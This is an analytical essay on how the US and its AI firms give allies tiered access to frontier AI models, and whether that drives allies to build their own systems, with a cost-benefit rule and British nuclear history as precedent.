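# Tiered allied access to frontier AI and the stability of alliance trust

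## What tiered access to frontier AI means

Under tiered access, some states get a capability in full, others get it later, in a weaker form or under conditions, and others do not get it at all. Governments have treated nuclear technology, intelligence and fighter aircraft this way for decades, and in 2026 the practice reached artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build the strongest AI models, and the governments of those two countries can decide who else may use them. A leading state is one whose firms or agencies produce a capability and which decides who else may have it. Tiered access raises the question of whether a leading state can stay ahead of its allies permanently, or whether they will respond by building their own systems.

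ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, already faces a version of this. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency gained access to Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds and exploits weaknesses in software. Anthropic had promised the access around the start of June, after what The Next Web called weeks of contentious negotiations. Most EU members are American allies through NATO, but none of them controls whether ENISA keeps the model. Mythos 5 runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the US government can order the company to shut foreigners out, as it did for 18 days in June 2026. A European agency could come to depend on the model to find flaws in hospital or power-grid software, then lose it in the week of an attack.

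### Frontier models and the states that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the term to the largest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but not to the specialised AI that security products have used for years. Because the definition is relative, a model can lose this status when a better one appears. A nuclear bomb design from the 1950s still produces a working bomb, but an ally that received today's best AI model and nothing afterwards would soon be behind again.

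Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They estimate that the two producers hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, while the cost of the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that most countries also lack the energy supply and technical talent. National wealth is not enough either. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Europe, which has money, industry and leading research institutions but lacks an integrated capital market, abundant cheap energy, cloud companies on the American scale and a joint procurement system that could pay for one frontier model after another. Sustaining the spending is the hard part, since a state that struggles to afford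 one generation must then pay for the next.

### Renting a model, holding it, downloading it

How much power the leading state has over an ally depends on where the model sits.

With hosted access, the model stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and the user sends it questions over a network. The host can watch what the user does, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic, for instance, keeps all traffic to models of the Mythos class for 30 days to detect misuse. The company says that it does not train on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Even so, a cyber agency that uses the model to examine its own country's networks could leave a foreign firm holding a month of data on their weaknesses.

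Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. A state could hold weights because it trained the model itself or because a developer agreed to install a copy in a data centre under the state's control. If relations then went bad, the state would keep the copy but lose updates, and unless it could improve the model itself, the copy would lose value every month. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build a fully open AI search system, cautions that weights alone may not give an organisation enough control, because independence also includes the ability to build and maintain the system.

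An open-weight model has weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, though the developer can decline to publish the next version. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead this field, and for some purposes their models are a serious substitute for closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 and leading American models tried to break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole task in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the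 result compares Kimi K3 with something close to what a vetted partner gets, not the version on public sale.

### Four ways to make a tier

A leading state or its companies can put an ally on a lower tier in four ways, and 2026 supplied an example of each:

- Later access: ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, by the count in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).
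- A weaker version: Anthropic sold the public Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 except that it passes questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model.
- Restricted uses: Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, as the company explained in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- The power to cut off: the American order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic, unable to check nationality, switched them off for everyone.

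The first three of these came from a company that was sorting customers by how far it trusted them with a dangerous tool. Most American firms, like most European ones, got Fable 5 and not Mythos 5. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted use of its cyber models for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Governments are now adding their own layer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a White House executive order of 2 June 2026 that sets up a voluntary preview of certain new models for the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are included. Chicago Policy Review expects the two layers to merge into a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American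 product.

The mixture of company and government control is awkward for an ally, which may not be able to tell who put it on the lower tier. Anthropic widens access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", and an outsider who has waited three months cannot easily tell whether the delay came from a cautious company, a slow negotiation or a US government department. RUSI objects less to tiers themselves than to the lack of published criteria and of any recourse for those on the lower tier.

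How much a weaker version matters depends heavily on the user. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never use the fallback model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. A ministry drafting documents would hardly notice the difference, but for a cyber agency it could be nearly total. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, which defenders also run to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. (The model refused outright in those tests, while in ordinary use an older model answers instead.) Kimi K3's safeguards did not keep it from attempting offensive operations in the July test. For these tasks, a free Chinese model might therefore serve an ally better than the public version of the best American one, even though the access policy is meant to keep allies close.

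Unlike the other three, the power to cut off access can exist even when access is equal. An ally might receive the same model on the same day with no limits on use, and a single letter could still end its access. Chicago Policy Review contrasts this with arms exports, since a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it, while the host of an AI model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it.

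### When a tier is permanent

A permanent tier is a capability gap that the leading state maintains over its allies through successive generations of the technology. Even a short delay can create one if it is constant. If a developer releases a new version every three months and an ally receives each one three months late, the ally eventually gets every model but never has the current one. A single late delivery does not create a permanent tier if the ally catches up before the next model appears. Neither does the power to cut off access, which creates no capability gap until someone uses it.

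ENISA's experience in 2026 looks a little like that. When Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a limited group in April, European agencies were mostly excluded. The Decoder, citing a POLITICO survey of officials at eight national cyber agencies, reported that only Germany's agency had confirmed talks with the company, and that even this agency had not been able to test the model. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but version 5.1 was already out and remained closed to the agency for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). It is too early to call this a permanent tier, although it is suggestive that the EU was behind on three versions in a row. The whole sequence took about five months, and Europe's position improved during it. ENISA had meanwhile also received OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives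 EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

### Trust is an estimate

Alliance trust is an ally's estimate of how likely the leading state is to support it when needed. Like any probability estimate, it can be high or low, can be wrong, and changes with evidence. It differs from goodwill, which consists of liking, shared values and the habit of working together. An ally can feel warmly towards the leading state and still doubt that it would take risks on the ally's behalf. Even when relations are cold, an ally may be quite sure of being defended because the leading state's own interests require it.

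Goodwill and trust diverged in June 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an analysis from an American think tank that works on transatlantic relations, found that relations between European and American cyber specialists stayed robust after the cut-off, thanks to years of joint operations and shared intelligence. It also found that allies had started to discuss a future in which they could not take access to the best AI for granted. The German Marshall Fund calls the strong relations between specialists "trust", but by the definition above they are goodwill, and the allies' doubts about access concern trust. Goodwill may have survived because the American government was worried about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and nobody meant to punish allies. That is less reassuring about trust, because allies lose the tool whether or not anyone meant to harm them.

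An ally also makes more than one such estimate. It may judge continued access to a model unlikely and military help in a war very likely. Much of "the stability of alliance trust" concerns whether disappointment over access lowers the ally's confidence in military help, which is an empirical question.

### How far an ally goes

Hedging means preparing for the loss of an ally's support while remaining in the alliance. It comes in degrees, and a four-step scale makes it possible to compare different kinds of hedge, such as an AI programme and a nuclear one.

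| Step | What the ally has | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No preparation | A cyber agency relies on one foreign hosted model and has no substitute |
| 1 | A fallback it has bought or stored | The agency keeps an open-weight model on its own computers and practises switching to it |
| 2 | The means to build quickly if needed | The state has large public computing centres and a team that trains smaller models |
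| 3 | An independent capability | The state trains and runs its own model, good enough to replace the foreign one, without another state's permission |

Step 1 is the hedge most governments can manage, and Woodward and Rogoyski include it in the strategy they recommend for small and middle powers. A second supplier counts only if the same government cannot cut off access to both. ENISA's access to OpenAI's models protects it against a dispute with Anthropic but not against an order from Washington.

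Several European plans aim for a higher step on the scale. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand the infrastructure that supports frontier AI, points towards step 2. In Britain, a coalition that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK is aiming for step 3 with what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Neither plan changes a country's position on the scale until it is carried out, and RUSI, which reports both, doubts that the push for sovereignty will produce genuine independence.

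Step 3 applies to the model, not its supply chain. If it required an entirely domestic supply chain, even the United States would fail, since it depends on Taiwanese factories for leading-edge chips and on Dutch machines for printing them. The ally's model also doesn't have to match the leading state's, but it must do the job for which the ally relied on the foreign model.

Tiered access has "driven" an ally to build if the ally has reached step 3 and would not have done so with full, dependable access. Buying a fallback does not qualify, because a prudent government would store an open-weight model even if it trusted Washington completely. The second condition matters because states also build AI for reasons that have little to do with being shut out. For example, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February 2026, months before the June order.

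The scale leaves out political consequences. An American ally that moves only to step 1 using Chinese models may worry Washington more than one that spends heavily on a European model at step 3. Woodward and Rogoyski judge the open-weight hedge to be more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

### Why the evidence is mostly about bombs and spies

The AI record covers only months, and building an independent capability takes years. An ally that decided in June 2026 to train its own frontier model would have little to show by December. Nuclear weapons and intelligence provide decades of cases in which a leading state withheld something vital from its allies. The outcomes are known, and many of the archives are open. These cases resemble AI in more than secrecy and expense. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear state promises to use its weapons if necessary to defend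 an ally. The ally relies on a capability that another state holds and can decline to use when the ally needs it, much as it would with hosted access to an AI model. Sharing a weapon design is closer to sharing the model's weights.

These cases deserve some caution because they are few and not independent. Of the seven nuclear histories that matter most here (Britain, France, China, West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan), six have the United States as the leading state, and all seven took place during the Cold War. Washington changed its policy after seeing what earlier allies had done, and later allies knew how it had treated the earlier ones, so the seven cases provide much less information than seven independent ones would. The sample also favors well-known cases, because allies that never considered building a bomb left no records of it for historians to study.

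## Theories of when an ally builds its own

A few related cases can be made to fit almost any story, so it helps to settle what each theory predicts before examining the cases. Four theories are relevant, though none was developed with AI in mind. Two come from the study of alliances and nuclear weapons, one from the economics of contracts, and one from research on global financial and data networks. They overlap considerably, and a single inequality captures most of what they share.

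### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that allies have two fears about each other. Abandonment means that an ally defects, whether by changing sides, leaving the alliance or failing to give support that it promised or was expected to give. Entrapment means being dragged into a conflict over interests that are mainly the ally's. Easing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that firmly backs its ally gives it less reason to leave, but may embolden it to start a conflict. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe the opposite mistake, in which a state restrains its ally so hard that the ally doubts the relationship and leaves. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he could do little about it because he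 feared losing both partners if he loosened them.

Tiered access to AI creates the same dilemma. If Washington gives an ally its best hacking model, the ally might use it to provoke a third country, but withholding the model gives the ally a reason to doubt Washington. The ally can try to get better access by showing loyalty. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the conditions to include limits on technology cooperation with China, and an ally that accepts them ties itself more closely to an American quarrel.

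There is much less evidence of entrapment than the theory suggests, at least for the United States. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally to risk a conflict and the United States then fought to defend it. It also notes that Washington attached conditions to alliances it considered risky, which may partly explain the absence of such cases. Either way, fear of being dragged into a war is a weak reason to put a close ally on a lower tier.

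Snyder also thought the dilemma was mild in a world of two superpowers. West European states had no alternative protector, and the United States would defend them anyway to contain Soviet power. He thought disputes inside NATO dragged on because allies who are fairly sure of each other can quarrel with little risk. If AI, with its two producer states, works similarly, one would expect years of loud complaint about access but few allies leaving, and complaint alone would be poor evidence that trust is failing. However, an ally can download Chinese model weights without joining China, whereas no NATO member in 1984 could rely on the Soviet nuclear deterrent while being protected by the American one.

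Snyder notes in passing that a state gets the most bargaining power over an ally from a weak, ambiguous commitment, though a firm, explicit one gives it the most leverage over an enemy. This helps to explain why American access policy is vague. RUSI complains that Washington publishes no criteria for its tiers, but Washington may find the lack of criteria useful.

### The hold-up problem

The hold-up problem in economics resembles abandonment but can occur without a war. It arises when one party invests around an asset that another party controls. Before investing, the first party could have dealt with anyone, but afterwards it depends on the other party, which can then change the terms.

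Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over the machine's life, adds $4,000, so the owner breaks even. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim it can't afford the agreed rate and push it down to just above $3,500, and the owner will accept because nobody else offers more. With no second customer, the floor would be $2,500, which covers the running costs plus the $1,000 a day the press would earn if the owner moved it elsewhere.

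A press owner can also squeeze the publisher, which is the case that matters for an ally renting a model. An owner who knows that the publisher has no other printer can allege breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. A contract gives the publisher limited protection, because a newspaper can't wait for a court to enforce it. Publishers who expect this either keep standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money and avoid investments that lock them in, or buy the press.

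Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. They explained that newspapers have to be printed on time, while books can be printed a little later and anywhere in the country. Applied to AI, this suggests that an ally should own, or at least keep a standby for, the models it uses for urgent work, such as responding to a cyber attack. It can rent models for translation and drafting, so it does not need to replace foreign models for every purpose.

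A supplier's fear of losing future business also protects the companies that buy from it. The same fear restrains AI developers, whose foreign revenue is growing. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June 2026 order overrode this commercial interest, and the government that issued it did not stand to lose subscribers.

### Weaponised interdependence

When users around the world depend on the same few suppliers, a state can exploit that pattern of dependence, which Farrell and Newman (2019) call weaponised interdependence. They argue that as networks grow, newcomers connect where everyone else is already connected and companies prefer the efficiency of a central exchange, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Nobody designs the hubs as weapons, but many of them are in the United States, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what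 passes through, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also shut others out, which is called the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition by the bargaining advantage it gives, which a state can have without cutting anyone off.

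A government with authority over a network's hub also needs domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both monitor the financial messaging system, through which banks instruct each other to move money, and exclude others from it. On the internet, Washington could monitor on a huge scale ("This is a home game for us", as a former head of the National Security Agency put it), but it had no legal means of making American internet companies cut other countries off. By 2026, it had the legal means to do so for AI models. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. The order went to a single company, and customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

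Farrell and Newman also explain why, in the long run, closing a chokepoint harms the state that controls it. States stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, and every use of the chokepoint adds to the disadvantages. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of global supply chains, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to remove Russia from the financial messaging system led Moscow to look for substitutes. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, thought that defection by allies was the most likely way for an American-centred network to break up, because West European states have the means to set up credible alternatives.

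However, their evidence for exit comes mostly from rivals, who had little trust to lose. The European example was weaker. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, some European policymakers explored ways to finance trade outside the American system, but Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term. Woodward and Rogoyski think the scramble for alternative suppliers after the June order confirms the prediction of exit. But finding a second supplier is only step 1 on the hedging scale, and most theories would predict it.

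Oil is hard to weaponise because many producers sell into a liquid market with no single point of control. A plentiful supply of good open-weight models would make AI more like oil and weaken the mechanism the theory describes.

### Willingness and opportunity

Many states resent depending on a foreign capability, but few replace it. The political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs tried to explain which states build their own nuclear weapons, first in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) and then in a book. In their account, a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing when it faces a grave threat that no ally reliably covers and the security it would gain from a bomb exceeds the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity when its own strength or a powerful protector deters enemies from attacking the programme before it is finished.

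A protector's promise to defend an ally removes the ally's reason to build nuclear weapons, but its power also deters attacks on the ally's nuclear programme. An ally is therefore most likely to build the bomb when its protector is reliable enough to deter such an attack but not reliable enough to make the programme unnecessary. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, count ten states that have built the bomb and more than a dozen others that started military programmes and stopped. They found that every state that built it saw its situation as highly threatening, and that every weak state that built it had a protector.

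They also concluded that a protector can stop a weak ally by threatening to withdraw its protection, because the ally could not finish a nuclear programme alone. A strong ally can carry on without help, so only a firmer commitment will stop it. The protector must either make that commitment or accept another nuclear state.

Opportunity means something different for AI than for nuclear weapons, because nobody is likely to attack an ally for building its own model. The obstacles are chips, electricity and skilled people, and the leading state has some control over the chips. Debs and Monteiro doubted that restricting supplies stops a determined nuclear programme. They thought it mostly raises the price, because a state fearing for its survival will pay almost anything. Most allies do not depend on AI for survival and have cheaper substitutes, so a higher price should deter them much more.

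### A decision rule

The willingness condition becomes a usable rule once the cut-off enters it as a probability. An ally builds its own system if

p × D > C

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, D is the loss that the ally's own system would avert if the cut-off came, and C is what the system costs per year. Dividing both sides by D gives the threshold: the ally builds when p is greater than C/D. Every figure in the rest of this section is illustrative, a round number that shows how the rule behaves and not an estimate for any country.

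If an ally's own system would save it $60bn in a cut-off and costs $10bn a year, building it is worthwhile when the annual chance of a cut-off exceeds 10/60, or 16.7%. That is one cut-off every six years on average, or about a 60% chance of at least one within five years. If the ally already has an open-weight model running on its own computers, that fallback handles most of the urgent work. A national system would then save only a further $20bn, and the threshold rises to 50%. Sharing the cost lowers the threshold. If five allies without the fallback split the $10bn, each pays $2bn a year, and one cut-off every thirty years is enough to justify the system.

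| Illustrative case | D | C | Build if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally, no fallback | $60bn | $10bn | 16.7% |
| One ally with an open-weight fallback | $20bn | $10bn | 50% |
| Five allies sharing, no fallback | $60bn | $2bn each | 3.3% |
| Five allies sharing, with a fallback | $20bn | $2bn each | 10% |

If the fallback costs $1bn a year to keep running, the ally's average cost is $60p bn if it does nothing, $(1 + 20p) bn if it relies on the fallback, and $10bn if it builds. The fallback is the cheapest of the three for any p between 2.5% and 45%. This wide range suggests that step 1 should be the normal response to an unreliable supplier and step 3 a rare one.

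The formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points the same way. It treats a dominant state's power as the result of other countries being poor substitutes for it. The paper estimates that this power rises disproportionately as the state nears control of the entire supply of some input, and concludes that a country can therefore gain much of the available security from modest diversification. It also warns that countries that each insulate themselves without coordinating fragment the world economy inefficiently. With the figures above, five allies building separately would spend $50bn a year on protection they could buy together for $10bn. Sharing creates its own hold-up problem, however, because each ally depends on the other four to keep paying.

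The length of a cut-off matters as much as its likelihood. If a full year without the model costs $60bn and losses accumulate evenly, an 18-day interruption like the one in June 2026 costs about $3bn. Even if an interruption that long were certain to happen every year, it would not justify spending $10bn. In practice losses don't accumulate evenly, and 18 days that coincide with a major cyber attack could cost more than a quiet year without the model.

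Nobody knows p. Foreigners have had commercial access to chatbots of this kind for roughly four years, and the United States has issued one order of this sort in that time. One event in four years is consistent with a true yearly rate of a few per cent and also with one above 50%, so p could be above or below any threshold in the table. Two allies could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same June order.

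### What a wider gap does

If the leading state's models pull further ahead, allied hospitals, banks and ministries hand more work to them, so losing access would hurt more and D rises. But to avert that larger loss, the ally needs a system that matches the newest models, which costs more to build, so C rises too. The threshold falls if D grows proportionally faster than C, and rises if C grows faster. If D doubles to $120bn while C goes from $10bn to $15bn, the threshold falls to 12.5% and building looks more attractive. If C instead triples to $30bn, the threshold rises to 25%.

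Woodward and Rogoyski note that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined ally can always build last year's model. But an open-weight model that is just as good may already be available for free. The rule counts only the loss that a national system averts beyond what the fallback would avert, so a national model no better than the open-weight one averts nothing extra. D then falls towards zero however far ahead the frontier is.

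D and C can also rise in proportion. If both triple, to $180bn and $30bn, the threshold stays at 16.7%, and an ally that puts p at 10% still doesn't build, but its expected yearly loss rises from $6bn to $18bn. A leading state that judged the health of the arrangement by counting its allies' AI programmes would miss this increase.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out prestige and the interests of people who profit from a national programme. Debs and Monteiro discuss two rival explanations of this kind for why states build nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans emphasises leaders whose nationalism mixes fear with pride, while Etel Solingen emphasises whether the ruling coalition wants economic integration or self-sufficiency. Debs and Monteiro reply that such pressures have never produced a bomb without a serious threat. That reply applies poorly to AI, because a bomb earns nothing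 on an ordinary day, while a national model can serve customers, train engineers and work in a language that foreign companies neglect. If a $10bn programme brings in $6bn of such benefits, the net cost is $4bn and the threshold drops from 16.7% to 6.7%. An ally that wanted a national model anyway can also use a cut-off to justify it publicly.

A long build time weakens the case for an ally to build its own system, because spending begins at once and protection arrives years later. If a system takes five years to finish and the ally plans over ten years, it pays $100bn for five years of cover, and the threshold for building doubles to 33%. Relations may also improve before the system is finished, which is one way that nuclear programmes have ended.

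The rule also treats p as fixed, but the leading state could respond to an ally's programme with the cut-off that the programme was meant to insure against. Or Washington could threaten to withdraw something the ally values far more than AI, such as troops stationed on its territory. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, this threat should work only on allies that could not face their enemies alone.

Finally, an ally may start a programme for the bargaining leverage it brings, even if finishing it would not be worthwhile. According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018), American intelligence concluded in 1975 that several allies had done this with nuclear technology. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea sought more military help and firmer defence commitments, while Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa. Volpe argues that such leverage peaks in a "Goldilocks zone", when a state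 first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. A state with less capability cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one with much more cannot credibly promise to stop. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cautions that an unfinished nuclear capability can cause instability instead of bringing influence.

The bargaining value of a programme can be large enough to change whether it is worth starting. Suppose an ally with the original figures puts p at 15%, just too low to justify building. It could spend $2bn a year on a partial programme with a one-in-three chance of winning guarantees that cut p to 3%. Those guarantees would save it $7.2bn a year on average, so a one-in-three chance of them is worth $2.4bn a year, more than the programme costs. An AI version would probably be around step 2 on the hedging scale, and an observer could easily mistake it for a failed attempt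 at step 3.

### Stable or brittle

The theories support two opposed predictions about a large capability gap. One is that it makes tiers stable, because allies cannot afford a substitute and the dominant state's power is greatest when substitutes are poorest. Governments complain but stay, much as Snyder's NATO members did. The other is that it makes tiers brittle, because dependence deepens every year. Each cut-off then does more damage, and allies that had ignored the risk all raise their estimates of it at once. An article in Chicago Policy Review combines both views: American leverage lasts only while the gap is wide enough to make access valuable and the terms are credible enough that allies prefer to stay. Clayton and colleagues similarly find that a dominant state can gain by committing itself to limit coercion. But a wide gap also makes coercion more tempting, so the leading state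 would have to make its most convincing promises when it has the most to gain from breaking them.

Both theories predict that allies will buy fallback models, so those purchases cannot show which theory is right. The timing of spending is better evidence. If cost is the deciding factor, allied programmes should shrink or merge as the frontier moves away, even after a cut-off. If fear of a cut-off is the deciding factor, spending should jump after each one, most of all in the countries that relied most on the foreign model. The June 2026 order allows a comparison because it affected every ally on the same day, and the allies depended on the models to different degrees. An ally's behaviour after readmission is even stronger evidence. A programme meant as insurance should slow down once the leading state offers a guarantee the ally believes, while one driven by prestige or industry should continue.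 Testing these predictions might be possible with several years of budget data, but not with announcements alone.

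## How Britain, France and China built nuclear weapons after help was withheld

Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, each after a superpower ally had refused to help it. The refusals drove these countries to build weapons only if they decided to build after being refused, and would not have done so if help had continued.

A superpower could protect an ally but withhold the means of making a bomb (designs, materials and training), or do the reverse. The Soviet Union offered China protection from 1950 but help with a bomb only from 1957.

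### Britain loses its place

Britain was initially ahead of the United States. In 1941, when the American programme was still small, a committee of British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. The work then moved to North America, which was out of range of German bombers and had the money and electricity that the factories needed.

Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed on terms for atomic cooperation in August 1943. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or share information with third parties without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange everything, but the two countries would share knowledge about designing, building and operating large plants only by separate arrangement. Britain therefore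 had full access to the science but only conditional access to the engineering, and it needed both to build its own bomb.

A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two men agreed that collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it, according to the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944). Congress never saw this private note. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy, and Churchill had to supply a photograph of his.

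In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation", but they meant different things by it. Arneson recounted the dispute for his State Department colleagues in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information for its own plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials worried about a plutonium reactor in a country so exposed to attack. They also said they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset the talks there on international control of the bomb.

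In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, which made it a crime to pass secret atomic data to foreigners, including allies. It also barred sharing even industrial uses until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements. McMahon told Churchill years later that the Act would not have passed if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

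Britain still had one bargaining counter, uranium. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally. Britain had little use for its half yet, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. A new bargain in January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore and cut British stocks to what current projects needed. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, and with it Britain's right to be asked before the Americans used a bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, and Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted even there. (Signals intelligence, which a separate agreement covered, kept flowing throughout.)

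In January 1947, Attlee and five other ministers decided to build a bomb. They did not tell the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of the decision sixteen months later from a brief answer to a question.

Britain would probably have built a bomb even with American help. It had announced its large plutonium reactors by the spring of 1946, before the McMahon Act became law. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, concluded from government files that the decision was not a response to an immediate military threat. She described something closer to an instinct that a great power had to have every major new weapon. Attlee gave a different reason in retirement. There was no NATO in 1947, and he said nobody could be sure that the Americans would not return to isolation. The Act can only have sharpened that fear of abandonment, but the fear was about losing American protection,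 not about access to weapon designs. Help with designs would have given Britain a bomb sooner and more cheaply.

The best evidence on the other side comes from 1949 and 1950, when the American and British governments discussed a joint programme in which the United States would make most of the weapons and allocate some to Britain. The British took the idea seriously, but the talks collapsed after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union. A generous American offer might therefore have kept the British programme small, although probably only if the offer included bombs that Britain controlled.

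### Britain's way back

Britain's 1952 test did not lead the United States to resume full nuclear cooperation. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) had already loosened the law slightly, allowing certain restricted data to go to other nations if the President approved and Congress was informed. A further change in 1954 let allies learn what they needed for military planning, such as a weapon's size and weight, but neither change covered weapon design.

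Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Eight months later, Congress amended the law again so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. The congressional committee in charge explained that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, not just test a few bombs. Only Britain qualified, twelve years after the United States had cut off nuclear cooperation. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August, according to the UK Parliament's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958).

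The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 offers another explanation for the timing. It frightened the US government, which wanted its allies' scientists. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, justified the agreement by the need to pool resources and recalled how fruitful the wartime partnership had been. His good relations with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also helped. But Sputnik alarmed every NATO member, and only Britain received weapon designs. Sputnik explains why the law changed in 1958, but Britain benefited because it already had its own bomb.

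### Skybolt and the new dependence

Britain now had warheads and needed something to carry them. It had spent about £60 million developing its own missile, Blue Streak, according to the National Security Archive (1962) transcript of Macmillan's account. Blue Streak would have been based at fixed sites near towns on a small, crowded island, and Macmillan told President Eisenhower that Britain would drop it if it could get anything else. In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell him Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. Eisenhower wanted a base for American submarines in return, and Britain gave him Holy Loch in Scotland. Macmillan later said he had relied on a gentlemen's understanding rather than the terms of the contract.

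In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled the Skybolt missile. It was late and over budget, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, expected only 20 to 30 per cent of the missiles to work. The United States had two other systems to fall back on, but Britain had none. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records McNamara's plan to offer the British three alternatives.

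This is close to the hold-up problem. Britain had given up its own missile and handed over a base, and then depended on a supplier that could change its mind. But the United States cancelled the replacement missile for its own reasons, not to extract money from Britain. The motive did not change the harm to Britain, or to allies after the June 2026 order.

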